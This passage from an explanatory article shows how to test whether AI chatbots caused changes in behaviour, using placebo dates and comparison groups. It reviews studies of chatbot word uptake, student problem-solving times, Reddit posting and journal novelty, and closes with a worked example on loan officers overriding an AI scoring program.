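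Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that needed no start date. They randomly assigned 496 people to play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed the pattern. Picking up a word is a very mild form of influence, but the result shows that a chatbot can change what people say without their noticing.

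### Comparison groups that were already drifting apart

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* compares two kinds of mathematics problem on the learning platform ALEKS. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a graph problem requires them to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students had simply become faster, time spent on both kinds should have fallen.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* found that college students' time on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. The researchers then removed the data after 2022 and tested false breaks in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021.

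| Break | College, change per quarter | High school, change per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (false) | +0.0071 | +0.0046 |
| 2019 (false) | +0.0063 | +0.0041 |
| 2020 (false) | +0.0055 | +0.0036 |
| 2021 (false) | +0.0048 | +0.0031 |
| End of 2022 (real) | −0.0284 | −0.0341 |

The figures are changes in the logarithm of time, so −0.0284 means a fall of about 2.8% per quarter. Before ChatGPT, students were becoming slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. Several of these false breaks are statistically significant, so Brogly and McElroy's rule would have excluded this result. But the earlier trend runs in the opposite direction, so it can't explain the later fall. Allowing for it increases the estimated decline for college students from 27% to 36%, assuming the trend would have continued in a straight line. Similarly, some of the 91 headline features may have responded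 both to chatbots and to something earlier, and a significant control date doesn't rule that out.

The study's best evidence comes from college placement tests. In unsupervised tests, response times on word problems fell by about 12% relative to graph problems. They did not change in supervised tests, where students could not easily use a chatbot. A general improvement in speed should have appeared in both kinds of test. The study also found no change at false break dates.

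On randomly assigned questions, supervised students' odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems, while unsupervised students' odds rose by 85%. The researchers report no effect in these data at any of the four false breaks, but the data begin only in late 2020, so the 2018 and 2019 breaks have no earlier period for comparison. The researchers also did not observe who used AI. Still, the supervised results measure unaided skill, as Oberman's index requires.

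A comparison between two groups can also mislead if they were already diverging in the expected direction. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared several kinds of Reddit community with hobby communities, where people mostly share projects and photographs. After ChatGPT's release, posts in communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities (p = 0.002). But when the researchers repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, the average fall was also about 18%, so the relative decline had been going on at that rate for years.

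Posts in communities for practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, rose by 5.1%, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. Post numbers have some bearing on human influence, since people who ask each other for advice help shape each other's decisions. However, the main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, and it counts questions without measuring whether anyone followed the answers.

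### Papers written before their publication date

The date on a record can be much later than the behaviour it records. Safari and Babaei studied 13,847 articles published from 2020 to 2025 in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026). They measured novelty by how far each title and abstract differed in meaning from the most similar articles of the previous two years. After 2022, novelty fell by 0.176 standard deviations for authors at institutions outside the main English-speaking countries, relative to those at institutions inside them.

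Safari and Babaei counted 2023 as the first year after ChatGPT, but they acknowledge that researchers may have written some of that year's articles before the chatbot existed. As a check, they moved the break to 2024, and the estimate shrank to 0.137. If ChatGPT caused the fall and most of the 2023 articles predated the chatbot, the estimate should have grown, because unaffected articles would no longer dilute the later period.

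On the rough assumption that every year had the same number of articles, the two estimates together would put 2023 about 0.17 below the earlier years and 2024–25 about 0.18 below them. Almost the whole change would then have appeared in 2023, when ChatGPT had the least opportunity to cause it. Some authors may have used ChatGPT while revising accepted papers, but a change in topics or in who was publishing is at least as plausible an explanation.

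The study's placebo test is inconclusive. A false break in 2022 gave a fall of 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, but there were only two earlier years to compare it with. Podcasts and preprints are better suited to testing an exact date because they are published sooner after they are recorded or written.

### A procedure for testing an anchor date

These studies suggest a procedure that an analyst could use for any of the four milestones, or for a more local date.

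1. Before looking at the results, write down who came into contact with AI at the anchor date, which way the indicator should move, and how long the change should take to appear in the records. For journal articles the delay could be a year or more.
2. Find a comparison group that lived through the same events with less contact with AI, and check whether the two groups were already drifting apart.
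3. Repeat the whole analysis at every earlier date the data allow. *Let Time Tell* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, recommends making each placebo estimate from data before the false date only. This avoids the advantage that the podcast study may have given its placebo periods.
4. Compare the real result with the placebo results in size and direction, and correct for autocorrelation and for the number of indicators tried.
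5. Try rival dates, including events unrelated to AI such as a change in interest rates or the start of the pandemic.
6. Look for a situation in which any effect of AI should disappear, as it did in supervised tests.

An anchor date can fail this procedure, but passing doesn't prove that AI caused the change. *Let Time Tell* likewise says that a clean placebo result means only that the test detected no problem. Another event could still have coincided with the real date and with none of the false ones. In the Codeforces study, the 2021 and 2022 dates both gave results, and neither matched a sudden change in the data.

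### Applying it to override rates

Boudreaux's proposed indicator, how often people override an AI recommendation, measures influence more directly than writing style does. Suppose a bank uses a scoring program that recommends whether to approve each loan, and loan officers can overrule it. The bank has monthly records from January 2019. In March 2024 it gives officers in half its branches a chatbot that summarises each application and explains the score. An auditor wants to know whether the officers have become more deferential.

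November 2022 is a poor anchor date here because the bank changed nothing that month, although some officers may have started using ChatGPT privately. The auditor uses March 2024, when some branches got the chatbot, and the other branches serve as the comparison group. She expects fewer overrides and allows six months for officers to get used to the chatbot, so she compares September 2023 to February 2024 with the same months a year later. The override rate falls from 12% to 8% in branches with the chatbot and from 12% to 11% in the others, so the drop is 3 percentage points larger in branches with the chatbot.

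To keep the placebo periods free of ChatGPT, she uses only records up to October 2022. These allow 29 comparisons of the same length. If two of them show a relative fall of at least 3 points, the p-value is

p = (2 + 1) / (29 + 1) = 0.10

The ones count the real result along with the placebo results. So a fall this large is unusual but not very rare, and the evidence is weaker still because the 29 periods overlap. The auditor would also try November 2022 and the dates on which the bank updated its scoring program, since a more accurate program would give officers less to correct. The auditor could then check days when the chatbot was out of service. If overrides returned to normal on those days, the chatbot probably caused the fall. If they stayed low, either something else caused the fall or the officers had lost the habit of checking. Planted errors would help the auditor distinguish between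 these two explanations.

Even a thorough test of this kind can miss the gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If the override rate had fallen by one point a year in every branch since 2019, the two groups would show no difference at any date. Comparing today's rate with the 2019 rate would show the decline, but not whether AI caused it.
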